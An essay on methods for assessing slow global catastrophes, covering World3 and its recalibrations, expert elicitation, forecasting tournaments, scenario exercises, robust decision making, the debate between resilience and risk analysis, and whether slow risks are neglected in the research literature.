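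An arrow's thickness measures how often researchers have studied a link, not how strong the link is. Merging the studies can also inflate the count. If a study connected world food prices directly to conflict, Richards and colleagues routed the connection through national prices, access to food and food insecurity. One study thus thickened four arrows, though it may not have examined the steps in between. Where studies disagreed about a relationship, Richards and colleagues used the version with the most support, which can hide real differences between countries.

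The diagram also gives no quantities or delays, so it cannot show which loops are stronger. Suppose a reinforcing loop makes soil damage grow by 5% a year and a balancing loop reduces it by 4%. The damage then grows by about 1% a year and doubles in 70 years. If the two rates are swapped, the damage halves in about 70 years, but the diagram is the same. Richards and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest using their diagram to improve quantitative models.

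### World3 and its critics

System dynamics turns such a diagram into equations. The modeller treats population, machinery, farmland and pollution as stocks, like water in a bathtub, and writes rules for how fast each one grows and shrinks. These rates depend on the other stocks, often after a delay. A computer calculates every stock for one period, uses the results to calculate the next, and repeats this for as many periods as the modeller wants.

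World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, covers the years 1900 to 2100. Two reinforcing loops drive its growth: more people have more children, and more industry allows more investment in industry. In the standard run, also called "business as usual", resources become scarce, industrial output falls, farms then receive less investment, and the death rate rises. *The Limits to Growth* presented its scenarios as illustrations of how such a system behaves, not as forecasts. But *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) concludes that World3 was a model of ideas that people both presented and criticised as if it were predictive.

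William Nordhaus made the best-known criticism in a 1973 article on World3's predecessor, a simpler model by the engineer Jay Forrester. Nordhaus called the model "measurement without data" because Forrester had not estimated its relationships from evidence. Nordhaus also argued that other reasonable assumptions about technology and population would prevent the collapse. Forrester, Low and Mass replied in *The debate on World dynamics* (1974). After an update of *The Limits to Growth* appeared, Nordhaus (1992) again objected to how little technical progress its model allowed.

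The criticism about data is less fair to World3 itself. Its makers collected a large amount of published data and documented their choices in a technical book. Some parameters still rested on a single source or on intuition, which matters because small changes in parameters can alter the results. In 1976, Vermeulen and de Jongh found that they could avert the model's collapse by changing three parameters by 10% each from 1975 onwards.

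In *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model* (2019), Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros tested this sensitivity more thoroughly. They gave every parameter a range based on the quality of the evidence for it, drew values at random, and ran the model a million times. The numbers varied widely, with the middle 90% of population estimates for 2030 covering a range of 3.76 billion people. Yet more than 95% of the runs had nearly the same shape, with growth followed by decline, and runs without a sharp fall were rare.

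These two findings are compatible. If three parameters each have a standard error of 10% and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are off by at least 10% in the required directions is about 0.4% (0.16³). If the three errors always occurred together, it would be 16%. Heath and colleagues assumed independence, so they may have underestimated how often collapse is escaped.

A more serious reason not to treat the million runs as a million pieces of evidence is that they all used the same equations. World3 has no separate stock of renewable resources, and Heath and colleagues say this omission makes some kind of collapse nearly certain. Varying the parameters shows what follows from the model's structure, but it cannot test whether that structure is right.

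### Why a good fit says little about the turning point

World3 has tracked the past fifty years fairly well, as its defenders often point out, but this is partly luck. Heath and colleagues found that birth and death rates had both been lower than in the standard run. These two errors partly cancelled, so the real population was only about 11% higher than the simulated one. Heath and colleagues also point out that a simple exponential curve, which includes no limits to growth, would have matched population and industrial output well.

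A small invented example shows why a model can match the past and still be wrong about the future. Suppose a society uses 1 unit of a resource in the first year and 3% more each year after that, and its output starts to fall once half the resource is gone. The date of the fall depends on how much there was to begin with:

| Original stock | Use in the first 50 years | Year in which output starts to fall |
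|---|---|---|
| 300 units | 113 units | 58 |
| 600 units | 113 units | 78 |
| 3,000 units | 113 units | 130 |

The three societies have identical records for fifty years. A model with any of these stocks fits the data perfectly, so the fit is no reason to prefer one turning point to another. Doubling the resource from 300 to 600 units delays the fall by only twenty years, which supports one of the main arguments of *The Limits to Growth*.

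Modellers call this a problem of identifiability, or whether the available data can reveal a parameter's value. *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) discusses it in models of living cells and organs. The paper warns that parameters the data barely determine can undermine predictions beyond the fitted data, and it recommends measuring different outputs or adding outside knowledge. In the example, a geological survey of the remaining stock would help more than another decade of consumption figures. Such a survey is hard to do for the whole world. *Understanding Global Systems Today*, which fitted a later version of World3 to data from 1995 to 2012, did not assess whether the world would overshoot its limits, because accurate data on those limits did not exist.

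Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, show how this works in World3. They compared the model with eight indicators, most of them over fifty years, and combined the differences into a single error score, where zero would be a perfect match. They then had a computer adjust 35 parameters again and again, keeping the changes that reduced the error:

| Version of World3 | Original resources | Error | What ends growth |
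|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Standard amount | 0.332 | Shortage of resources |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the standard amount | 0.347 | Pollution |
| Recalibrated | 1.3 times the standard amount | 0.272 | Shortage of resources, with pollution peaking about 50 years later than in business as usual |

The first two versions fit about equally well, although one has twice the resources of the other and collapses for a different reason. Business as usual matches industrial output better and business as usual 2 matches pollution better, so which fits better overall depends on how much weight each indicator gets. Earlier comparisons by Graham Turner favoured business as usual. Herrington's comparison, summarised in the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), favoured business as usual 2 and the scenario with new technology.

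The recalibrated version fits best, but some of its parameters are hard to believe. The delay before pollution does harm rose from 20 years to more than 110, and the share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75% to 102%. An algorithm that is allowed to change 35 parameters can reduce the error by making one wrong value compensate for another. The fit for human welfare also got worse, although the total error fell.

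In the recalibrated run, the collapse comes between 2024 and 2030. Nebel and colleagues warn against relying on this timing, because the two possible causes, resources and pollution, are the hardest parts of the model to compare with data. They used carbon dioxide as a proxy for all pollution, and fossil fuel consumption as a proxy for all nonrenewable resources. They add that the model's relationships hold only while growth continues, since people would reorganise their economies during a collapse. *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, an informal check against data up to 2025, suggests that the recalibrated model matched reality until about 2019 but no longer does, and attributes the mismatch to the economic data behind the model.

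World3 is therefore better at showing that delays can turn growth into decline than at showing whether or when this will happen.

### How experts are scored

Where models are this uncertain, analysts often ask experts instead. Structured elicitation is a set of rules for doing this carefully. In the Delphi technique, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer a question separately and give their reasons. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary, experts with extreme answers have to defend them, and everyone may then revise. The newer IDEA protocol drops Delphi's push for consensus. Experts discuss their disagreements directly and then make final estimates in private, which the organisers average.

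The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to average experts' estimates that gives better experts more weight. Each expert answers test questions whose answers the organisers know or can soon find out, and gives a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. Over twenty questions, a well-calibrated expert should miss about twice. One who misses ten times is overconfident and gets little weight. Several studies have found that this method does better than a simple average.

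When a risk has several steps, the combined estimate can also depend on whether organisers average the experts' answers before or after multiplying the steps. Suppose three experts estimate the chance of a war and the chance that such a war would cause a collapse. One says 10% and 90%, another 50% and 50%, and the last 90% and 10%. Multiplying each expert's own answers gives 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. Multiplying the two medians gives 25%. Organisers should therefore choose their method before they see the answers.

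Researchers have used elicitation to study sea level rise, which is a slow process. In a 2013 study by Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall, specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea by 2100. The median estimate was 29 centimetres, with a 5% chance of more than 84 centimetres. Bamber and Aspinall asked experts the same question two years later, without letting them see their first answers. This is a good test of whether people have a settled view, but it can't be used to tell who is right. An expert whose answer changed may have been guessing, or may have learned something in the meantime. Bamber and Aspinall described the experts as extremely uncertain, and Beard, Rowe and Fox consider this a strength of the method, since estimates of existential risk are often too confident.

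Experts may also refuse to answer. When David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they disputed that one could ever occur. He then asked them what fundamental reason ruled it out and what such a disease would have to be like. After that, all but one gave useful answers, which agreed reasonably well. The questioning clearly helped, but pressing people to imagine a disaster may also raise their estimates.

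### Forecasts that nobody can check in time

Forecasting tournaments score people on many questions about real events. The usual measure is the Brier score:

(f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who gives a 70% chance to an event that happens scores 0.09, and someone who gives it 20% scores 0.64, so lower is better. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project tested more than 2,000 people this way. Some, whom the project called superforecasters, did well on questions of every kind and outperformed professional intelligence analysts. But their advantage shrank considerably on questions about events more than a year ahead.

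In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest forecasting tournament on global catastrophes. It had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest mostly experts on particular risks. They estimated the chance that a catastrophe would kill at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 9% among the superforecasters and 20% among the experts, and months of discussion hardly brought the two groups closer.

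The five-year limit would exclude a slow catastrophe. If additional deaths caused all of the 0.29% yearly decline discussed earlier, they would total about 1.4% of humanity over five years. The question would then resolve as "no" even if these deaths eventually reached a quarter of humanity.

Nobody can score the answers before the end of the century, and even then a single outcome would be weak evidence about which group was right. The superforecasters put the chance of no catastrophe at 91% and the experts put it at 80%, so if none happens, the result would favour the superforecasters by only 1.14 to 1. If the superforecasters are right, it would take about 66 independent questions of this kind, on average, to favour them by 20 to 1. For a slow process, each question would need a separate century or a separate world.

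To get around this, the organisers of the 2022 tournament rewarded people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say about the distant questions. The reward encourages effort, but the forecasters could all agree and be wrong. Another approach is to trust the people who do best on short-term questions. That works if the same skill applies to distant ones, and Beard, Rowe and Fox see no obvious way to find out whether it does. Someone who is good at forecasting next year's wheat price may have no special insight into whether governments will cooperate after forty years of poor harvests.

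Another problem with prediction markets is that nobody would collect the winnings from a bet on human extinction. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question about extinction and asks people to answer in good faith. Beard, Rowe and Fox suggest using markets for near misses instead, such as a large asteroid passing inside the Moon's orbit. For slow processes, the equivalent might be several major grain exporters banning exports in the same year. Forecasters could build a track record on such questions within a decade, but it would not show how often a near miss leads to something worse.

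### Scenarios

A scenario, unlike a forecast, doesn't need a probability. In many scenario exercises, a few organisers choose the main storylines. ParEvo, a method that the evaluation specialist Rick Davies devised, lets a larger group develop them through a process similar to natural selection. A facilitator writes an opening paragraph, and each participant anonymously writes a continuation, so ten participants create ten stories. In the next round, each participant picks any existing story and adds a paragraph. A story branches if several people continue it and ends if nobody does. After several rounds, the group has a tree of possible futures, and the participants judge which of the surviving stories are most likely and which are most desirable.

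This suits gradual processes. Each round can represent five or ten years, no story needs a triggering event, and every contribution has to start from the conditions the last one left. The tree also records which possibilities the group dropped. But participants may prefer to continue dramatic stories, and may drop one about steady soil loss in the second round because nobody has anything exciting to add.

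One of the largest scenario exercises about slow damage was part of the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, which the United Nations launched in 2001. Researchers combined stories with computer models to describe four worlds in 2050, which differed in how closely countries cooperated and whether people tried to prevent damage to ecosystems or repaired it afterward. Pressure on ecosystems kept growing in all four, though large policy changes partly offset the harm in three. The researchers compared the consequences of each scenario but did not estimate how likely each was.

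Scenarios are hard to evaluate because they are not forecasts and so cannot be marked correct or incorrect. There is better evidence that they can distort judgement. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The typical answer was 0.14%. A second group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations, and the typical answer was 0.47%. The longer story cannot be more probable than the shorter one, but it is easier to believe because it gives a reason for the break. A scenario of gradual collapse usually contains many such reasons.

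Scenarios can also inform an estimate. Tonn and Stiefel (2013) evaluated a method in which people imagine ways humanity could die out, consider how much of the range of possible futures these cover, and then give a probability. This makes people think about more routes to extinction than the first one that comes to mind. The resulting estimate is better informed, but it is still an opinion, and nobody can score its accuracy.

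### What can people decide without a probability?

Some choices do not require precise estimates. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, note that a ranking of likelihoods can be enough for setting priorities. Other choices need more than a ranking. Baum gives the example of nuclear disarmament, which could make a major war less severe but more likely, so whether it reduces the overall risk depends on the size of both effects. In *Risk & Decision Analysis*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute says it is willing to quantify risks, but only when there is a rigorous enough basis for the numbers.

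Robust decision making is a way to choose a plan without agreeing on probabilities. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed it around 2000. Analysts use a computer to test a plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for what the failures have in common, change the plan to deal with it, and test again. They aim for a plan that does acceptably well in most futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

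David Groves and Lempert applied this to a water agency in southern California that did not know how climate change would affect its supply. The agency's plan worked in many futures but became very expensive when three things happened together: rainfall dropped sharply, imported water became scarcer than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could watch for these conditions and expand conservation and water storage if they appeared. It could see where its plan was weak without assigning a probability to each climate forecast.

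A simplified example shows how much this kind of analysis can avoid. A government is deciding how much grain to store against a long decline in harvests, which may turn out to be mild or severe. The figures are invented and represent total losses, including the cost of storage:

| Plan | Loss if the decline is mild | Loss if it is severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 0 | 100 | 85 |
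| Moderate reserve | 5 | 30 | 15 |
| Large reserve | 20 | 15 | 20 |

Regret is the difference between a plan's loss in a given future and the loss from the best plan for that future. The moderate reserve has the smallest maximum regret. It also has the lowest expected loss if the chance of a severe decline is between about 7% and 50%, so people whose estimates of that chance differ widely can still agree on the plan.

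If the chance is only 1%, however, storing nothing is better. Deciding to take the severe case seriously therefore involves a rough judgment of its probability. An analyst can make almost any precaution look necessary by adding more extreme futures, or make any plan look robust by leaving them out. The results also depend on the model that calculates the losses, and running it ten thousand times will not make up for an important feedback that it lacks.

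### Risk analysis or resilience?

Another response to poor estimates is to make society better able to withstand any disaster, instead of trying to predict which one will happen. *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* (Baum, 2015) compares this approach, called resilience, with risk analysis. Risk analysis emphasises reducing the probability and size of losses, while resilience emphasises keeping essential functions going by absorbing a disturbance, adapting to it or recovering from it. Baum finds the two about equally suitable for threats that nobody can identify or quantify, though some researchers prefer resilience for them.

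Baum's main reason is that threats are almost never completely unknown. If people had no information about a threat, neither risk analysis nor resilience would help them prepare for it, because they would not know which functions it might disrupt. With some information, they can make a rough estimate of risk as well as build resilience. During the Black Death, the Venetians did not know about bacteria, but they knew that something was spreading the disease and killing many people. They quarantined arriving ships, which could be described as managing risk or as increasing resilience. Baum also argues that when risk analysts study one component at a time and miss a threat to the whole system, this is bad practice and not a flaw in risk analysis itself.

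Baum thinks resilience is the weaker approach in some cases. If humanity faced a far more powerful artificial intelligence or extraterrestrial civilisation, no amount of stored food or spare equipment would help much, so it would be better to make the encounter less likely.

The opposing case goes back at least to *Searching for Safety* (1988), in which the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people who try to anticipate every danger spend heavily on disasters that never come, while general resources such as wealth, knowledge and spare capacity can help with whatever does come. Igor Linkov and colleagues argued in 2014 that risk analysis suits hazards people can identify, and that planners also need systems that can recover from hazards nobody foresaw. Baum's reply that no threat is wholly unknown does not fully answer this, because planners may know enough about a threat to justify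 keeping resources in reserve but far too little to estimate its probability.

Suppose ten independent dangers each have a 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe this century. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 9.6%. Eliminating one danger reduces it to 8.6%. A food reserve that would prevent a third of the catastrophes, whichever danger caused them, reduces it to 6.5%, and nobody has to know which danger is most likely. But if one danger accounts for almost all of the risk and a reserve does nothing against it, eliminating that danger would help more. An analyst needs at least a rough idea of the risks to know which situation applies.

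Building resilience is only partly useful against slow processes. Reducing a weakness such as dependence on a few crops helps in a drought, a war or an epidemic of plant disease, even if nobody can say which will come. But resilience usually means recovering after a disturbance, and a gradual decline may offer no pause in which to recover. Measures that build resilience can also hide the decline. Wells helped Syrian farmers get through individual dry years, but decades of pumping used up the groundwater they would need in later ones.

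Resilience is sometimes easier to measure than risk. A government can count how many months of grain it has stored and check that count today, rather than waiting until 2100. Whether six months of grain is enough depends on how many harvests could fail in a row and whether other countries would sell grain, so the count is useful only with some estimate of how severe the shortage could be.

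## Are slow catastrophes neglected because they are hard to study?

Counting the grain in a warehouse is easier than estimating how many harvests could fail in a row. A researcher who needs results within a few years may therefore choose the easier question even if the harder one matters more. If many researchers do this, easy subjects will get more research than hard ones regardless of how dangerous they are, and the amount of research on a risk will be poor evidence of its size.

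A small literature may be weak evidence that a risk is small. Suppose researchers have studied 40% of large risks heavily but only 20% of small ones, because they care somewhat about size and more about convenience. If a risk was equally likely to be large or small, learning that few people have studied it lowers the chance that it is large from 50% to 43%. If researchers ignored size altogether, the chance would stay at 50%. In neither case is the lack of research evidence that the risk is large.

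### Searching under the streetlight

Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) compare researchers who study only the coming decades to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because searching is easier there, though the keys may be elsewhere. They were writing about the future of civilisation over millions of years or more, so their complaint was about time horizons, not about some risks being harder to study than others. A catastrophe that takes eighty years falls partly within the decades researchers already study. But the comparison fits any subject in which the best data are not about the most important questions.

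In the joke, the drunk knows that he dropped his keys elsewhere. Researchers do not know where the largest risks are, and someone who doesn't know should usually start under the light. Suppose the keys are equally likely to be in the light or in the dark, and that searching the right place finds them 90% of the time in the light but only 10% of the time in the dark. The first search then has a 45% chance of success in the light and a 5% chance in the dark. If the drunk searches the light and finds nothing, his next search has a slightly better chance in the dark (9.1%) than in the light (8.2%). By this reasoning, researchers who choose subjects that are easy to study go wrong only if they stay with them for too long.

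### Complexity, bias and overconfidence

Kuhlemann divides risks into "sexy" and "unsexy" ones, and blames the neglect of the unsexy ones on their complexity, on cognitive biases and on a failure of imagination that comes from overconfidence. In the talk *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks*, Kuhlemann (2019) adds that people may also play these risks down or describe them as something else.

Difficulty is only part of the reason slow catastrophes are neglected; bias is another. Better data and methods should attract researchers if complexity is the main obstacle, but researchers might ignore slow catastrophes even with excellent data if the main obstacle is bias. Some biases also apply equally to sudden catastrophes. For example, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener argued in 2016 that people pay too little attention to dangers they have never experienced, which would include nuclear winter.

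Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* suggests that some scenarios get more attention because they are easy to understand and imagine. This is different from being easy to study. An asteroid impact is easy to imagine and to study. A hostile takeover by AI is also easy to imagine, but it is very hard to study because it has no precedent.

Overpopulation, Kuhlemann's main example, is a poor test of her explanation because scholars who write little about it may have considered the argument and disagreed.

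### What the field writes about

For *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, in July 2024 and found 3,437 documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They then compared the documents' reference lists, because two papers that cite many of the same works probably deal with related subjects. They gave a shared reference less weight if many other documents also cited it.

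A computer program sorted the documents into clusters by these links. The researchers removed documents with almost no links to the rest, and clusters in which "existential risk" had another meaning, such as the danger an illness poses to a patient. This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters. Four cover AI, climate change, pandemics and emerging biotechnologies, and another covers food security and resilience. The other five cover the field's foundations, governance, transhumanism, risk management, and reasoning about risk.

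If difficulty or slowness determined how much attention a risk gets, the results should look different from these:

| Subject | How the harm usually builds up | Past cases | Place in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Quickly, in the best-known scenarios | None | Part of the largest subject, AI |
| Climate change | Slowly | None on this scale | A close second |
| Pandemics | Quickly | Several | A cluster of its own |
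| Nuclear war | Quickly | One, with two bombs | No cluster of its own |
| Asteroid impact | Quickly | In the geological record | No cluster of its own |

The asteroid row also shows a limit of the method. Astronomers have looked for dangerous asteroids for decades, but the literature search would miss most of their work because they seldom call it research on existential risk. It would also miss soil scientists' studies of erosion and economists' studies of debt. Jehn and colleagues say that the relevant literature is much larger than the one they counted. If researchers describe slow dangers as problems of farming or finance, as we would expect from Kuhlemann's talk, the count will make those dangers look more neglected than they are.

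Counting documents by topic also mixes slow and sudden scenarios. Kasirzadeh argues that discussion of existential risk from AI concentrates on abrupt events and often neglects gradual ones. If so, gradual harm from AI could be one of the field's smallest subjects even if AI were its largest. To find out, someone would have to read the documents and record whether each describes a single event or many interacting causes.

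The review offers some evidence on what attracts researchers. In 2020 the number of new documents fell or stayed level in every cluster except pandemics, where it rose. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers switched subjects because of COVID-19. A slow process has no such event to attract them. A small group of authors also wrote most of the food security cluster, which began only in 2015, so a few people's interests can noticeably change what the field studies.

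Funding may also matter. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, report that by December 2021 the foundation Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million to projects on global catastrophic risks. AI's lead in the literature may therefore partly reflect donors' priorities, which may have little to do with how easy AI risks are to study.

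### How much climate research covers high warming

Climate change is the clearest evidence against the claim that researchers avoid slow catastrophes. It is slow and complex, yet the literature on it is enormous. Researchers may still avoid its most dangerous and least certain forms.

Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Betting on the best case*, looked for such a gap. They took the IPCC's fifth assessment report and its special reports up to 2020, and had a computer count every temperature written in the form "3°C". They compared these counts with the probability of each level of warming, using estimates from a 2015 book by Wagner and Weitzman. The results for a carbon dioxide concentration of 700 parts per million, compared with just over 410 at the time, were:

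| Warming | Probability | Share of temperature mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C or more | About two-thirds | Just over 10% |
| 6°C or more | 10% | Less than 1% |

More than half of the mentions were of 1.5°C, partly because the IPCC had written a special report on it at governments' request. But high temperatures were still underrepresented when the researchers left that report out. The gap disappeared only if they assumed much lower concentrations, around 450 parts per million with the special report included or 550 without it.

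Counting mentions is a crude way to measure research. Jehn and colleagues found that many mentions of 5°C to 10°C in IPCC reports had nothing to do with future global warming. One volume mentioned 8°C only three times, and one of those mentions was about local warming in the Arctic and another was about the best temperature for salmon. This suggests that the IPCC said even less about extreme warming than the raw counts imply.

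In an online discussion of *Betting on the best case*, a critic raised a more damaging objection. The critic pointed out that studies of climate impacts mostly use RCP8.5, a scenario of very high emissions that implies 4°C to 5°C of warming by 2100. The search would miss a chapter that discusses this scenario at length without writing "4°C". The researchers replied that they had not known how heavily the impact literature relied on RCP8.5, but that specific temperatures still matter because each scenario covers a wide range of them. That is true, but it doesn't support their claim that research "severely" neglects warming of 3°C and above. Luke Kemp, one of the researchers, later objected to measuring neglect by counting mentions of scenarios, and counting mentions of temperatures has much the same weakness.

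The critic also considered the probabilities out of date. A 2021 forecast by Peiran Liu and Adrian Raftery gives a median warming of 2.8°C by 2100, with a 90% range from 2.1°C to 3.9°C. This implies a roughly 35% to 40% chance of exceeding 3°C, which is still more than three times the share of mentions. The chance of exceeding 6°C by 2100 is negligible, so the scarcity of IPCC mentions of 6°C no longer looks like neglect, at least for this century. *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures*, a follow-up by Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, found that the IPCC began to shift its attention towards lower temperatures with the fifth assessment report. In an online discussion of that paper, one participant placed the research gap at about 2°C to 3.5°C. If that is right, the gap is in the range where the outcome depends most on how societies respond.

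Even if the gap is real, it could have causes other than researchers avoiding hard questions. Jehn and colleagues point out that governments adopted targets of 2°C and then 1.5°C and wanted research on them, that the IPCC works by consensus, which favours cautious statements, and that opponents have often accused climate scientists of alarmism. Difficulty may have contributed too, since the IPCC noted that numerical estimates of total damage above 3°C were rare, but the study does not separate its effect from those of the other causes.

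### When is unequal attention neglect?

Both studies show unequal attention, but neglect is a stronger claim. A subject is neglected if another study of it would do more good than another study of a more popular subject. Suppose an extra study of a slow catastrophe is only a tenth as likely to discover anything useful as an extra study of pandemics. If a useful discovery about the slow catastrophe would be five times as valuable as one about pandemics, researchers are still right to choose the pandemic study. If it would be twenty times as valuable, they are neglecting the slow catastrophe.

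Comparing how much research an outcome gets with how probable it is, as Jehn and colleagues did, is only a first step. Severe outcomes may deserve more research than their probability suggests, and questions that nobody can answer deserve less. To show that difficulty causes the neglect, one would also need to compare subjects of similar importance but different difficulty, or see whether researchers move into a hard subject once a new instrument or dataset makes it easier. But judging the importance of a little-studied risk requires some of the missing research.

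### Simple and complex approaches

Some scholars think the field's methods distort its subject, however many papers it produces. Cremer and Kemp criticise Toby Ord's distinction between direct risks, which could cause an existential catastrophe themselves, and risk factors, which only make one more likely. They argue that nobody understands human society and the Earth well enough to separate the two, since economists struggle to forecast output even a year ahead. But they think slow processes can be studied. For example, they praise the historian Walter Scheidel's evidence that inequality within countries tends to grow until a war, revolution, pandemic or state collapse reduces it.

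Cremer and Kemp also suggest that values may explain some of the field's priorities. Scholars in the field's most influential tradition judge a catastrophe mainly by its effect on the very distant future, so they give relatively little weight to a disaster from which humanity recovers. Someone with these values could give a century of famine low priority even if they were unbiased and did not find it hard to study.

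Gideon Futerman's *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* (2022) makes a similar criticism of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It contrasts a simple approach, which looks for the hazards most likely to kill everyone, with a complex one, which also studies vulnerabilities, feedbacks and cascades. In Futerman's example, a pandemic spreads through international trade, governments restrict transport, and the restrictions combine with climate change to cause famines that neither would have caused alone. It is unclear which of these is the "direct" risk.

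Futerman considers the simple approach incomplete rather than wrong, and thinks it makes progress easier. He calls it "the Newtonian physics of existential risk studies". He also acknowledges that interactions can reduce harm. In his research on solar geoengineering, the effects of a nuclear war seemed more likely to be slightly milder than worse if geoengineering was already under way.

Ord replied that both approaches are useful, but that he would "only add complexity when it is clearly needed to address a glaring fault", because a simple model can produce an insight that other people can check. He thought a complex model often improves its user's intuitions instead, which others can't check without working with the model for a similar amount of time. He was happy to wait for the complex approach to produce important results.

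Haydn Belfield, a participant in the *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* discussion, gave the example of Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson's research on how well island nations might survive various catastrophes. They found that New Zealand grows plenty of food but relies on road transport to distribute it, and had closed its only oil refinery. This result is useful and checkable, but it concerns one country's weakness rather than a worldwide cascade of failures.

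John Halstead, who had written a long report on climate change, defended the simple approach more forcefully. According to Futerman, Halstead's report treats climate change as a small existential risk because it could not cause extinction directly and adds little to the dangers that could. The 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* lends this some support. According to the review, extinction would also require that people be unable to learn about the threat and respond to it well enough. A slow threat usually gives them more time to do both. But the argument is about extinction, and a process could kill a quarter of humanity without coming close to killing everyone.

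Halstead also said that Futerman's argument "proves too much". If climate change could cause a catastrophe through cascades, so could other problems with similar economic costs, such as badly priced water, antimicrobial resistance, poor monetary policy and housing regulation. Halstead thought that the total risk would then be so high that "doom is almost certain", and that a world that fragile could hardly have reached its present level of technology. This is the most serious objection to the complex approach, because a method that implies every such problem is dangerous cannot help anyone choose between them. But "almost certain" is an exaggeration. Halstead named eleven such problems, and if each independently added a one-percentage-point risk, the top of the range he considered, the total would be about 10%, while reaching 90% would take about 230 problems.

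He then asked why bad weather had not set off such cascades in 1980 or the 1920s, when the world was poorer. Futerman answered that the highly globalised economy is recent, and that a 5% risk per century would probably not have produced a cascade yet. At that rate, the chance of forty years without a cascade is 98%. The answer is correct, but it also means that another forty years without one would hardly count against Futerman's view. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for climate change is just as hard to refute. Researchers can test smaller claims, such as whether exporters ban grain sales more often when stocks are low, and these are usually easier to identify when the chain of causes is simple.

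The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. Futerman thinks that in this field, claiming something will not contribute to a catastrophe requires more evidence than claiming it plausibly could. This standard protects against false reassurance, but a claim that something is merely plausible is almost impossible to refute. Futerman estimated that climate change adds between less than 0.01 and 2 percentage points to existential risk. The low end of that range may be close to Halstead's view.

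Futerman reports that Anders Sandberg imagines risks as a network with a tightly connected core and a sparse edge. In this picture, simple methods work well at the edge, where an asteroid impact presumably belongs, and complex methods are necessary in the core. Both approaches therefore have a use, and the remaining disagreement is about how much of the total risk is in the core.

Halstead wrote that anyone can see within about half an hour how advances in gene synthesis create a major risk, but of climate change he said, "I've been researching climate change for six years and struggle to see it." The first claim mainly shows that the biological danger is easy to explain. His six years of research are better evidence, but how much better depends on how easy a route to catastrophe would be to find. Suppose there was a 10% chance that such a route existed. If six years of work had an 80% chance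 of finding it, failing to find it would reduce the 10% to about 2%. If the work had only a 20% chance of finding it, the 10% would fall only to about 8%.
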